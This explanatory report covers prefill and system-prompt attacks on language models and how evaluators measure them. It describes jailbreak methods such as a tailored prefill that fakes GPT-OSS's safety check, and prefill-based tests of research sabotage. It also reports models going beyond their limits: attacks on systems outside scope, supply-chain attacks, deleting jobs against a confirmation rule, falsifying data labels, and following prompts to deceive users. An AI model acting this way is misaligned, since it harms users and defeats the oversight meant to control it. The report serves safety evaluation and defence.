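Most of the recent models in this test reason before they answer, so Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen models often wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the content was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The same output might be of little use to an attacker on a hosted service that shows only a summary of the reasoning.

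GPT-OSS resisted general prefills in its reasoning. The researchers got past this by leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer. They also wrote a tailored prefill that imitated the model's usual short safety check and rated the request as safe.

| Model | Prefill | One strategy | Any of 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | General, in the reasoning | 25% or less | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General, in the answer after empty reasoning | 92.2% | 99% or more |
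| GPT-OSS-120B | Tailored, in the reasoning | 92.2% | – |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | General, in the reasoning | 32.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Tailored, in the reasoning | 54.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Tailored, with the reasoning cut short | 83.8% | – |

Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS less capable. Under almost all the general strategies, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. With the tailored prefill, which keeps the reasoning, it fell by only 4.8 points, and the harmful replies were longer and more detailed. An attacker whose request needs real reasoning would therefore prefer writing the reasoning to skipping it.

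These results suggest that reasoning can move a refusal later in the output without making it secure. If a refusal depends on a safety check in the reasoning, an attacker who can write that check can also write its result. Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt hidden reasoning, which prevents ordinary callers from doing this. An evaluator can't assume the same protection when another company hosts an open-weight model because, as Struppek and colleagues note, several providers' APIs support prefilling.

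### Training a model to recover

Later defences mostly build on Qi and colleagues' remedy of training the model to refuse after a compliant opening. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to a clean input and an altered copy of it. Here the clean input is a harmful request, and the altered copy adds a prefill. The training target is the model's own probabilities for the first token of its reply to the clean request. Training pushes the model's next-token probabilities toward that target at every point along the prefill, so that a refusal can begin anywhere. A small amount of ordinary refusal training keeps the model from drifting toward compliance on both inputs.

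The researchers also tried three methods that compare the model's internal activity on the two inputs. On their own, these methods could hardly work because they had almost nothing to correct. The model processes text from left to right, and the prefill comes after the request, so the model's internal activity over the request is identical with and without the prefill.

Gautam and colleagues measured the compliance that prefilling added:

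prefill attack rate = P(comply, with prefill) − P(comply, without prefill)

On 50 pairs of requests and prefills not used in training, the researchers' output-based method cut this rate from 52% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

A model that complied with 30% of harmful requests whether or not the attacker used a prefill would score 0%, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that the model refused everything. With 50 pairs, the test could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The prefills were also fixed in advance, so the test can't show how the defence would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. Protection against one kind of attack also carries over only partly to another. On a different set of prefills, training Gemma against ordinary jailbreaks lowered its rate from 52% to 34%.

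*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed mainly against abliteration, but adds a prefilling exercise based on Qi and colleagues' method. At each training step, every harmful request in the batch is followed by a compliant opening from a pool of 86, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The tests used different openings. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harm, so the results are average scores, not success rates.

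Across eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the average harm score under prefilling was 0.339 with no defence and 0.036 with INSEP. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.101 with no defence, 0.062 with INSEP without the prefilling exercise, and 0.022 with the full method. Adding the exercise to another defence, ReFAT, lowered its score on the same model from 0.532 to 0.199. But training on harmful openings does not always lower the score. A third defence, ART, includes such openings in its training and still scored 0.302, worse than the undefended model.

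A defence can also get a low harm score and still break the model. A defence called LAT had the lowest average harm score under prefilling, 0.003, but it made one small Llama model refuse 86% of the harmless test requests. INSEP caused fewer such refusals, though the rate reached about 22% on Phi-4, its worst case.

INSEP's prefilling test used plain statements of willingness and headings made from the request. Neither resembles the fake system messages or invented citations that worked best for Struppek and colleagues, so the score of 0.036 may not hold against stronger prefills.

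*ShallowDefend* instead trains a model to begin with an assessment of the request, ending in a decision token that determines whether it answers or refuses. In the paper's measurements, the changes made by training are spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. The defense therefore doesn't depend on a stock refusal phrase. But an attacker with partial-turn prefill could try writing the assessment and decision too, much as the tailored prefill did with GPT-OSS.

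All these defences matter most when the attacker can't retrain the model. Brugere and colleagues found that after 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, a small Llama model protected by INSEP scored 0.717 for harm, almost the same as the unprotected version's 0.727. A provider that offers prefill on its own servers, with no fine-tuning, would therefore benefit more from training its model to resist prefilling than a company that publishes its weights.

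### Full-turn prefill in Anthropic's audits

With full-turn prefill, the model still chooses the first tokens of its reply, where refusal training acts most strongly. The main advantage of partial-turn prefill is that it supplies those tokens, and Anthropic accordingly describes it as the more powerful technique. But the invented replies in a full-turn prefill still change the context. If they show the model already giving part of a harmful answer, another part may look like the natural next message.

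Anthropic measures this in the automated audits it runs before a release. For the June 2026 audit of Mythos 5, its staff prepared about 1,450 scenario descriptions, mostly handwritten. Two investigator models each worked through the list, producing about 2,900 sessions per target. One investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 trained to help with anything, and the other was Mythos 5 itself. An investigator can set the target's system prompt, play its users and tools, insert earlier replies in the target's name, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A third model, Mythos Preview, read each session and scored it from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions.

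One dimension, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers concerning behavior after the investigator has inserted harmful replies. The judge scores it only in sessions that used prefill. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute saw a related tendency in its own tests, but Anthropic doesn't consider the behavior fully new or actively dangerous.

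Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse overall as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much less susceptible than Sonnet 4.6. A model can therefore match safer models overall and still be more vulnerable than they are when a caller rewrites its past replies. Evaluators who sent only user messages would have missed this difference.

These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic points out that their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios as well as on the model. More extreme scenarios would raise every score, and a score of 2 doesn't mean that 20% of attacks succeed. Comparisons are sounder because every target faced the same scenarios, investigators and judge. Changing the investigator never reversed a statistically significant difference between two models. The tests still vary somewhat between targets, since the investigators decide when to insert replies and what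 to put in them. Comparisons between audits from different dates are less reliable if the scenarios or the judge have changed.

The main audit also tested the model without its surrounding classifiers, so it can't show how often a full-turn attack would succeed against the public product, Fable 5.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. That score combines many kinds of concerning behavior. Mythos 5 shows that the score can't replace a separate measure of prefill susceptibility.

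### When only the history can be edited

Many evaluators now use a service that rejects partial-turn prefill but lets developers edit the conversation history. They should first confirm that it rejects prefill by sending a request that ends in an unfinished assistant message. The service might return an error, continue the message, or treat the fragment as finished and write a new reply. Only the continuation is partial-turn prefill. Evaluators should test each model, because older models from the same provider may still accept prefill that newer ones reject.

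The evaluator must then assume that an attacking developer will write replies in the model's name. A fair test puts harmful requests after invented conversation histories of different lengths and kinds, including some in which the model appears to have already agreed or partly answered. The evaluator should search for histories that elicit harmful answers, using as many attempts as the threat model allows and keeping the deployed classifiers on. If the service stores conversations on its own servers, the evaluator should also check whether a caller can still supply their own history.

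The attacker may also be able to imitate the closed feature. They can put an unfinished answer in a completed earlier message, then add a user message asking the model to continue. Compared with true prefilling, this gives the model an extra chance to refuse, but the attacker can make many attempts. Where the service accepts logit bias, the attacker can force a few opening tokens, and a prompt found by guided search can make a compliant opening more likely. Closing partial-turn prefill stops the attacker from directly setting q to 1 in the formula. It doesn't lower r, so any other way of raising q will still work if the model was never trained to recover.

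An evaluator with privileged access to partial-turn prefill can estimate r directly. If the model usually recovers and refuses, that is good evidence its refusals would withstand other attacks on the opening words. If it usually continues, the public product may still be safe, but its refusals depend heavily on attackers never getting a compliant opening. The evaluator should then spend more of the budget looking for ways to get one.

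## Prefilling as a test method, and whether models notice

Prefilling also lets evaluators put a model in the middle of a situation that would rarely arise on its own. Suppose a model working as a research agent begins to sabotage its task once in 100,000 sessions. An evaluator who wants to know what it does next would need about 10 million sessions to collect 100 cases. With prefilling, the evaluator writes the first steps of the sabotage as if the model had written them, and gets 100 cases from 100 sessions.

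If s is the chance that the model begins to misbehave, and c is the chance that it carries on once it has begun, then

P(begins and carries on) = s × c

A test with inserted misbehavior estimates c but gives no information about s. The estimate of c is sound only if the model responds to the inserted steps as it would to its own.

### AISI's continuation test

In one version of its test for sabotage of AI safety research, AISI inserted a conversation history in which the model was already compromising the research, then counted how often the model actively continued. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports the results. The last column of the results table covers only cases in which the model continued and the inserted history included reasoning. In those cases, AISI treats a mismatch between reasoning and output as covert behavior.

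| Model | Continued compromising the research | Reasoning and output did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |

The older models continued so rarely that their figures in the last column must be based on few cases. Without inserted misbehavior, Mythos 5 never compromised the research.

AISI is unsure what the 14% means for deployment, since the model might never take the inserted actions on its own. But it gives several reasons to take the result seriously. In real use, a model might start doing something harmful because the user's intent was unclear at first, because small misdeeds grew into larger ones, or because an unusual context changed its persona. A model that tends to continue would then do more damage. One misaligned copy of a model might also spread its behavior by prefilling other copies.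 A model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it elsewhere, though AISI doesn't know whether the two tendencies are related. The test covers only research sabotage, and all the models could distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked.

The result is easy to misreport. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes Mythos 5 as "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. That figure is the ratio of c for Mythos 5 (14%) to c for Mythos Preview (2%), measured after someone else has begun the sabotage. The sentence seems to describe the ratio of s × c, which is unknown.

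### Replaying real sessions from just before the damage

To test for destructive actions, Anthropic staff searched internal sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, for cases where a Claude model had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. They cut each session just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions. In preliminary runs, fewer than 2% of continuations had their first destructive command after the eighth action.

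The continuations ran in a simulation. When a model tried to read a file that the original session had used, it got the real file. Opus 4.7 invented the results of all other commands, following a long description of the environment that kept them consistent between runs. Opus 4.7 also scored each continuation from 0 to 10 on several scales, based only on the model's actions, not its reasoning or commentary.

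Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its actions tended to do wider damage, for example to shared databases instead of local code. It acted destructively and bypassed safety guardrails more often than Opus 4.8. These scores don't measure how often a user would see such behavior, because every test began after some model had already gone wrong. Anthropic flags only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

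Choosing the moments this way also creates a selection effect. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models were more destructive when they continued their own transcripts. Opus 4.6, for example, looked worse on sessions it had begun. This can happen even if no model is worse overall.

Suppose models A and B each encounter risky moments involving files and risky moments involving databases equally often. A acts destructively in 20% of the file moments and 2% of the database moments, and B does the reverse, so each has an overall rate of 11%. An evaluator who collects A's destructive sessions will get ten file moments for every database moment. A's expected rate on that collection is (10 × 20% + 1 × 2%) / 11, or about 18.4%, and B's is about 3.6%.

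| Source of the transcripts | Model A's rate | Model B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| A's destructive sessions | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| B's destructive sessions | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| Average of the two | 11% | 11% |

Anthropic corrected for the effect in the same way. It collected transcripts from several Mythos and Opus versions, tested every model on each version's transcripts, and averaged the results. The correction works less well for a model that contributed no transcripts. If that model had its own weakness, such as mishandling passwords, the other models' transcripts would seldom test for it, and the model would look safer than it is.

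Using other models' transcripts creates a different problem, because the model under test must continue work in a style that isn't its own. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic gives this as one reason it uses real sessions sparingly in its automated audits.

### Measuring whether models notice

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell inserted text from their own. It measures detection, where the model says the text isn't its own when asked, and resistance, where the model moves away from the position in the inserted text.

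Harmful text would have muddied the measurement, since a model may reject it for being harmful without noticing that someone else wrote it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in the model's name, usually arguing for the option it didn't prefer, in one of three places:

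- In the thinking condition, the model continued a piece of reasoning that broke off in mid-sentence.
- In the direct-answer condition, it continued the first 25 words or so of a reply, which is partial-turn prefill.
- In the past-round condition, it saw a complete earlier reply and a user message asking for its final answer, which is full-turn prefill.

Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text, and it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its preference.

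| Condition | Detected | Detected but followed the text | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own replies as inserted. These detection rates are also conservative, since it detected 95% of the insertions in the thinking condition with the most effective prompting the researchers tried. But detection fell when the question didn't mention tampering, so the rates depend heavily on how the evaluator asks.

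The last column matters most to an evaluator because the transcript may not show that the insertion failed. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer without comment, especially in the past-round condition, where it did so in 53% of the cases in which it resisted. In one example, the inserted reply stated a preference for a manicured lawn. Opus 4.5 then chose a wildflower garden but treated the inserted reply as its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value.

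Most of the other models were much less likely to notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never noticed, although they sometimes resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, detected 89% of insertions in the thinking condition.

### What gives the inserted text away

Detection and resistance respond to different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose by a factor of 4.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% detection rate would rise to about 54%. The rewording had almost no effect on resistance. When the text argued against the model's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. The other two Claude models followed much the same pattern.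 For Gemini 3 Flash, detection depended on the direction of the argument but not on the style.

The researchers also tried 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, which were more serious. On these, Opus 4.5's resistance in the thinking condition rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered replies) fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. When it objected, it blamed the question or called the inserted text its own mistake. So a model that refuses to continue inserted wrongdoing may disapprove of it without noticing the insertion, and that disapproval is what an evaluator hopes to measure.

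The results were different for longer transcripts of AI agents at work. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misbehavior, such as research sabotage or an AI copying its own weights to another server, and cut each one off somewhere in its last quarter. After the model had continued the transcript, they asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 said they were not in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 really misbehaving to use as a control, and it might have disowned those too.

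Models can also give the right answer for a poor reason. In ordinary coding sessions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thinking process behind a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere, the testing software had added tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The tested models could see these tags, but people reading the transcripts couldn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence, and it correctly disowned 34% of a set of chat transcripts with the tags and 10% without them. Evaluators should therefore inspect the raw requests that reach the model as well as the displayed transcript.

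A model may react to foreign text even if it never disowns it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.056, and two with 50% each give 0.693. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when it read its own replies than when it read other models' replies to the same questions. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-70B, a prefill on a topic the model hadn't been going to choose also raised the entropy of the text that followed.

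When G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether its answer had been prefilled, it often answered correctly. They then replaced its stored record of the user's question with one that matched the prefill, and it stopped reporting the insertion. The replacement affected a different part of the model's internal activity from the one that tracked how surprising the text was. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a model can react to an insertion without reporting it. G. and Lindsey conclude that behavior after a prefill differs from natural behavior, which complicates the use of prefilling in evaluation.

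### What awareness does to a result

Let d be the share of trials in which a model treats the inserted turns as someone else's. Let m be its rate of misbehavior when it treats them as its own, and n its rate when it doesn't. The test observes

observed rate = (1 − d) × m + d × n

If the model always behaves well after disowning the turns, n is 0 and the observed rate is (1 − d) × m. In this example, the model that looks four times safer is really twice as likely to continue its own misbehavior:

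| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the inserted turns as foreign (d) | 20% | 90% |
| Misbehaves when it treats them as its own (m) | 10% | 20% |
| Observed rate | 8% | 2% |

The same arithmetic applies to AISI's comparison. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could both have an m of 15% and still produce their results of 14% and 1% if Mythos 5 disowned about 7% of the inserted histories and Opus 4.8 about 93%. Such a gap seems unlikely between two closely related models, particularly as Mythos 5 was better at telling real conversations from imitations. However, spotting a test and recognizing one's own words are different skills, and AISI's summary doesn't report how often each model disowned the inserted actions, only that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 1.3% of these trials. If awareness can only lower the rate, Mythos 5's true m on these transcripts is at least 14%, while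 the older models' low figures are less certain.

Awareness could also raise the rate, because a model that thinks the situation is fake may see no harm in playing along. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, saw something like this in Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

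An evaluator can't correct the result just by asking the model afterward and dividing by 1 − d. In 28% of direct-answer trials, Opus 4.5 followed the inserted text and then disowned it, so its later answer doesn't show how it treated the text while writing. Discarding every trial in which the model disowned the text doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining trials may differ in other ways.

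A better check is to make the insertion harder to notice and see whether the behavior changes. Wang and colleagues had each model write the inserted text itself, imitating five of its own normal replies. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three conditions to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance also fell, but by less. If a model's misbehavior rate stays the same after such a change, detection probably wasn't affecting the result much. If the rate rises, the original test understated it.

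### What outside researchers must imitate

Researchers without special access can still run much of a continuation test, because an agent's past actions are complete messages and full-turn prefill is enough to insert them. On newer Claude models, however, they can't use partial-turn prefill, which stops the model mid-sentence and makes it continue. This also limits research on whether models notice prefilling. Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of model and provider for partial-turn prefill, and only 23 passed. Their main benchmark includes no Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, and for Opus 4.6 they had to rely on tests that replace complete replies.

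Reasoning is harder to imitate. The researchers couldn't write hidden reasoning for closed models, so they opened a visible thinking section in the reply instead. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought such a reply had been altered, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, usually that visible section. Its detection rate in the thinking condition may therefore not apply to real hidden reasoning. Outsiders who edit a Claude conversation may also have to leave out the model's earlier hidden reasoning, because the API can reject it once the history has changed. The model then sees its earlier actions without the reasoning behind them, which may look unnatural.

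AISI could read the models' full reasoning, which is how it found that Mythos 5's reasoning often didn't match its output. A researcher who sees only a summary can count how often a model continues the sabotage but can't reliably tell whether it is hiding what it does. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, so they are useful for developing a test. But the open models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark almost never detected ordinary insertions, so a method that works on them may fail on a Claude model.

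AISI could not repeat its continuation test on Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic kept that model out of pre-release testing in the UK. The closest published evidence is the full-turn prefill score in Anthropic's audit, where Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. Some audit sessions also inserted reasoning, which commercial users can't do, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the score.

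## System prompts: when the developer may be the attacker

Besides writing the model's past replies through prefilling, a caller can write its instructions in the system prompt. Providers train their models to give those instructions more weight than anything a user types, which makes sense as long as developers are more trustworthy than users. But anyone can become a developer by opening an API account, so an attacker can get the same authority.

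### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions by source, which they called the instruction hierarchy, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that many attacks worked because models treated a developer's instructions, a user's message and the text of a web page as equally important. They therefore trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. For example, if a bank's system prompt limits an assistant to questions about accounts, the assistant should answer in French when a user asks it to, but ignore a user who tells it to forget the bank's rules.

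OpenAI's Model Spec still ranks instructions in this way. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the developer (called the operator), then to the user. It compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer, who can restrict an employee's work without giving reasons but can't order the employee to harm customers. Both companies therefore want the model to obey developers only within limits.

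The limits matter because obedience affects hostile users and hostile developers in opposite ways. Let a be the chance that the model puts the system prompt ahead of whatever conflicts with it. Let g be the chance that it refuses a harmful instruction, whoever gave it. As a rough model,

hostile user's success = 1 − a

hostile developer's success = a × (1 − g)

where the hostile user is trying to override a legitimate system prompt.

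| Obedience to the system prompt (a) | Refusal of harmful instructions (g) | Hostile user succeeds | Hostile developer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| 99% | 80% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 99% | 95% | 1% | 5% |

More obedience to the system prompt nearly stops the hostile user but slightly helps the hostile developer. Only a higher g protects against the developer, so a provider can better protect against both by training the model to judge what an instruction asks for as well as where it came from. Training for obedience may also lower g, because a model that learns to defer may object less often, so a provider has to measure both obedience and g.

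### Tests of hostile users and hostile developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy. An automated attacker called GPT-Red plays a user who tries to override system or developer instructions, and the model passes when it resists. If one query in 10,000 succeeds, and queries are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one success. This is a strong result against hostile users, but it is no evidence about how the model handles hostile developers, because a model that obeyed every system prompt would score 100%.

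Anthropic's automated audits include a score for harmful system prompt compliance, which covers cooperation with harmful instructions from a developer, and a related score for instructions to deceive the user. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but did somewhat worse on both of these. Anthropic found that in some cases it followed system prompts that told it to promote a product or a political position without revealing the instruction, or to claim to be human even when a user asked directly. This was still rare, and about as common as in other Claude models from the past year. In July, Anthropic found no significant regression in Opus 5 on the group of misuse scores that includes these two.

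Sonnet 5's mixed results are what one would expect if training for obedience had drawbacks, but Anthropic doesn't identify a cause, and there could be other explanations.

The MASK test checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or a system prompt. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts that steer the model toward a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to assert such claims. Its reasoning showed that it recognized them as false but considered the requests "low-harm", so better detection of falsehoods wouldn't fix the problem.

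The audits use scenarios that Anthropic prepared in advance, whereas a hostile developer can keep rewriting the system prompt until one works. Anthropic came closer to imitating this in another test, SHADE-Arena, which instructs a model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic used an automated process to search for the system prompts that made the models hardest to catch, then ran every model with every prompt and reported each model's best result. To learn how far a hostile developer could get, an evaluator needs a similar search that tries to maximize harmful compliance.

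A bug bounty run by Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan also gave attackers control of the system prompt. They tried to get Opus 4.8 to complete offensive hacking tasks despite safeguards much like those on Fable 5. By June 5, 2026, about 100,000 attempts had produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and none that worked across tasks. The classifiers probably account for much of this result. A classifier outside the model isn't trained to obey the developer, so a hostile system prompt has no authority over it. Unlike a real developer, though, the participants couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it, or run highly automated attacks, since they had no API access.

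### A safeguard that lives in the prompt

A system prompt can also be a safeguard. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. For example, they more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute and attributed diagnoses to users who hadn't mentioned them. Anthropic rewrote the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and reported that the updates had "largely dealt with" the problem.

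The evidence comes from simulated conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout. In June, Fable 5 passed 58% of these conversations through the API with no system prompt, and 96% with the claude.ai prompt.

Anthropic repeated the comparison in September. This version is easier to interpret because Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 both ways without the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production, leaving the system prompt as the main difference.

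| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |

The samples are small. The margin of error for Fable 5.1 is 14 percentage points without the prompt and 7 with it, but the difference between the two results is much larger than these margins.

The claude.ai result doesn't cover an API caller, because the safeguard is text that Anthropic's website adds to each conversation. It isn't part of the model's weights. Suppose a company builds a companionship app on the API:

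- If the company sends no system prompt, the 60% figure is the best available estimate for Fable 5.1.
- If it sends a prompt about the companion's name and personality, neither column applies. The result could be better or worse than 60%.
- If it sends a prompt that tells the model to keep distressed users talking and away from outside help, neither column applies, and 60% may be far too optimistic.

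Only the last of these companies is an attacker. The second may not have thought about suicide when it wrote its prompt, but its users would still be at risk. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but developers decide whether to do so.

Unlike developers, users of claude.ai can't delete the system prompt, so they can only try to persuade the model to ignore it. The safeguard then depends on the instruction hierarchy, and it holds better the more reliably the model obeys its system prompt.

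Even on claude.ai, the prompt didn't fix everything. In June it reduced the suggested substitutes and unprompted diagnoses, but it did less to stop the model from agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to address this, which again helped only partly. Anthropic considers further training a possible remedy for what the prompt can't fix, and training would also protect users of other companies' products.

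The prompt also affects areas other than mental health. In a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response 5.33% of the time without a system prompt and 0.47% of the time with the claude.ai prompt. The prompt also raised refusals of legitimate requests from 0% to 0.34%. Much of the harmful output without a prompt involved illegal drugs. The model would decline the explicit question and then supply related practical detail. Anthropic deliberately grades this area strictly and marked many answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

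A system prompt can change which model looks safest. Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five models in that test without a system prompt, but with the claude.ai prompt it was only 0.01 percentage points behind the leader. In the June self-harm test, Sonnet 4.6 did better than Fable 5 without a prompt (74% against 58%) and worse with one (82% against 96%). In the child safety conversations from the same month, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 did worse on claude.ai (85%) than without a prompt (92%). That difference is close to the margin of error, but a safety prompt may not help every model.

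### One sentence about internet access

AISI found a larger effect from a smaller change when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. The model was supposed to attack only the exercise's target, but in 60 of 499 runs (12%) it attacked systems on the simulated internet. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. For example, Astra wrote such code for an open-source project and invented identities to win its developers' trust.

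The first version of the exercise didn't state whether the internet was in or out of bounds. AISI then edited the scope, which defines what the model may attack, to rule out internet access more explicitly. The behavior fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the edit was in a system, developer or user message. The result therefore shows that wording matters, but not whether the same wording would work better in a higher-ranked message.

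Customers can't infer from either rate how often Astra would do this in real use, because the model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. The two rates can still be compared if the runs differed only in wording. In that case, a developer who leaves out a sentence about scope, carelessly or on purpose, may get a much more dangerous agent than one who includes it. The sentence reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since two failures in 500 are consistent with a true rate above 1%.

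Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found another such effect in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels.

A prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. It tested four models in simulated workplaces with and without the policy, and counted the runs that ended in harm, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak.

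| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For the three older models, the policy prevented more than half of the harmful outcomes. The policy made little difference for Astra, probably because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Astra's lead over Sol was 5 percentage points with the policy and more than 15 without it, so an evaluator who tested only with the policy would have seen only the smaller lead. The gap between the two columns estimates how much of a model's good behavior a developer can remove by deleting the policy.

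### System messages added later

Developers used to set the system prompt once, at the start of the conversation. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic began allowing additional system messages mid-conversation, and its auditors now use this feature.

An honest developer can use a mid-conversation system message to give a long-running agent new instructions or remind it of old ones. A hostile developer can begin with an innocent system prompt, see where the model refuses, and then use the authority of the system role again by adding a message that claims to authorize the request. A test that sets only the opening system prompt would miss this attack. The audits measure how readily a model accepts claims of permission it can't verify, and Mythos 5.1 accepted them more readily than Opus 5. That score covers claims from any source, so it doesn't isolate system messages.

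Late system messages are also an imperfect safeguard. In one audit of Opus 5, a system message sent when a session resumed said that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals didn't count as standing permission. The model quoted this reminder in its reasoning, then decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic notes that the model never raised this reasoning with the user. A system message only makes the model less likely to go ahead, so a developer who needs a guarantee should have the software block deletions until the user confirms them.

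The newest models in these tests came out in September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the rates for the latest models may differ.

### How auditors use the system prompt

Auditors need control of the system prompt for much the same reason attackers want it. To learn whether a model would leak a company's secrets, an auditor has to give it a role at a company, with colleagues, tools and rules. If the auditor described all this in a user message, the model would give the rules less weight, and the conversation would look less like a real deployment. In Anthropic's September audit, the investigator models could write the target's system prompt in each of about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios.

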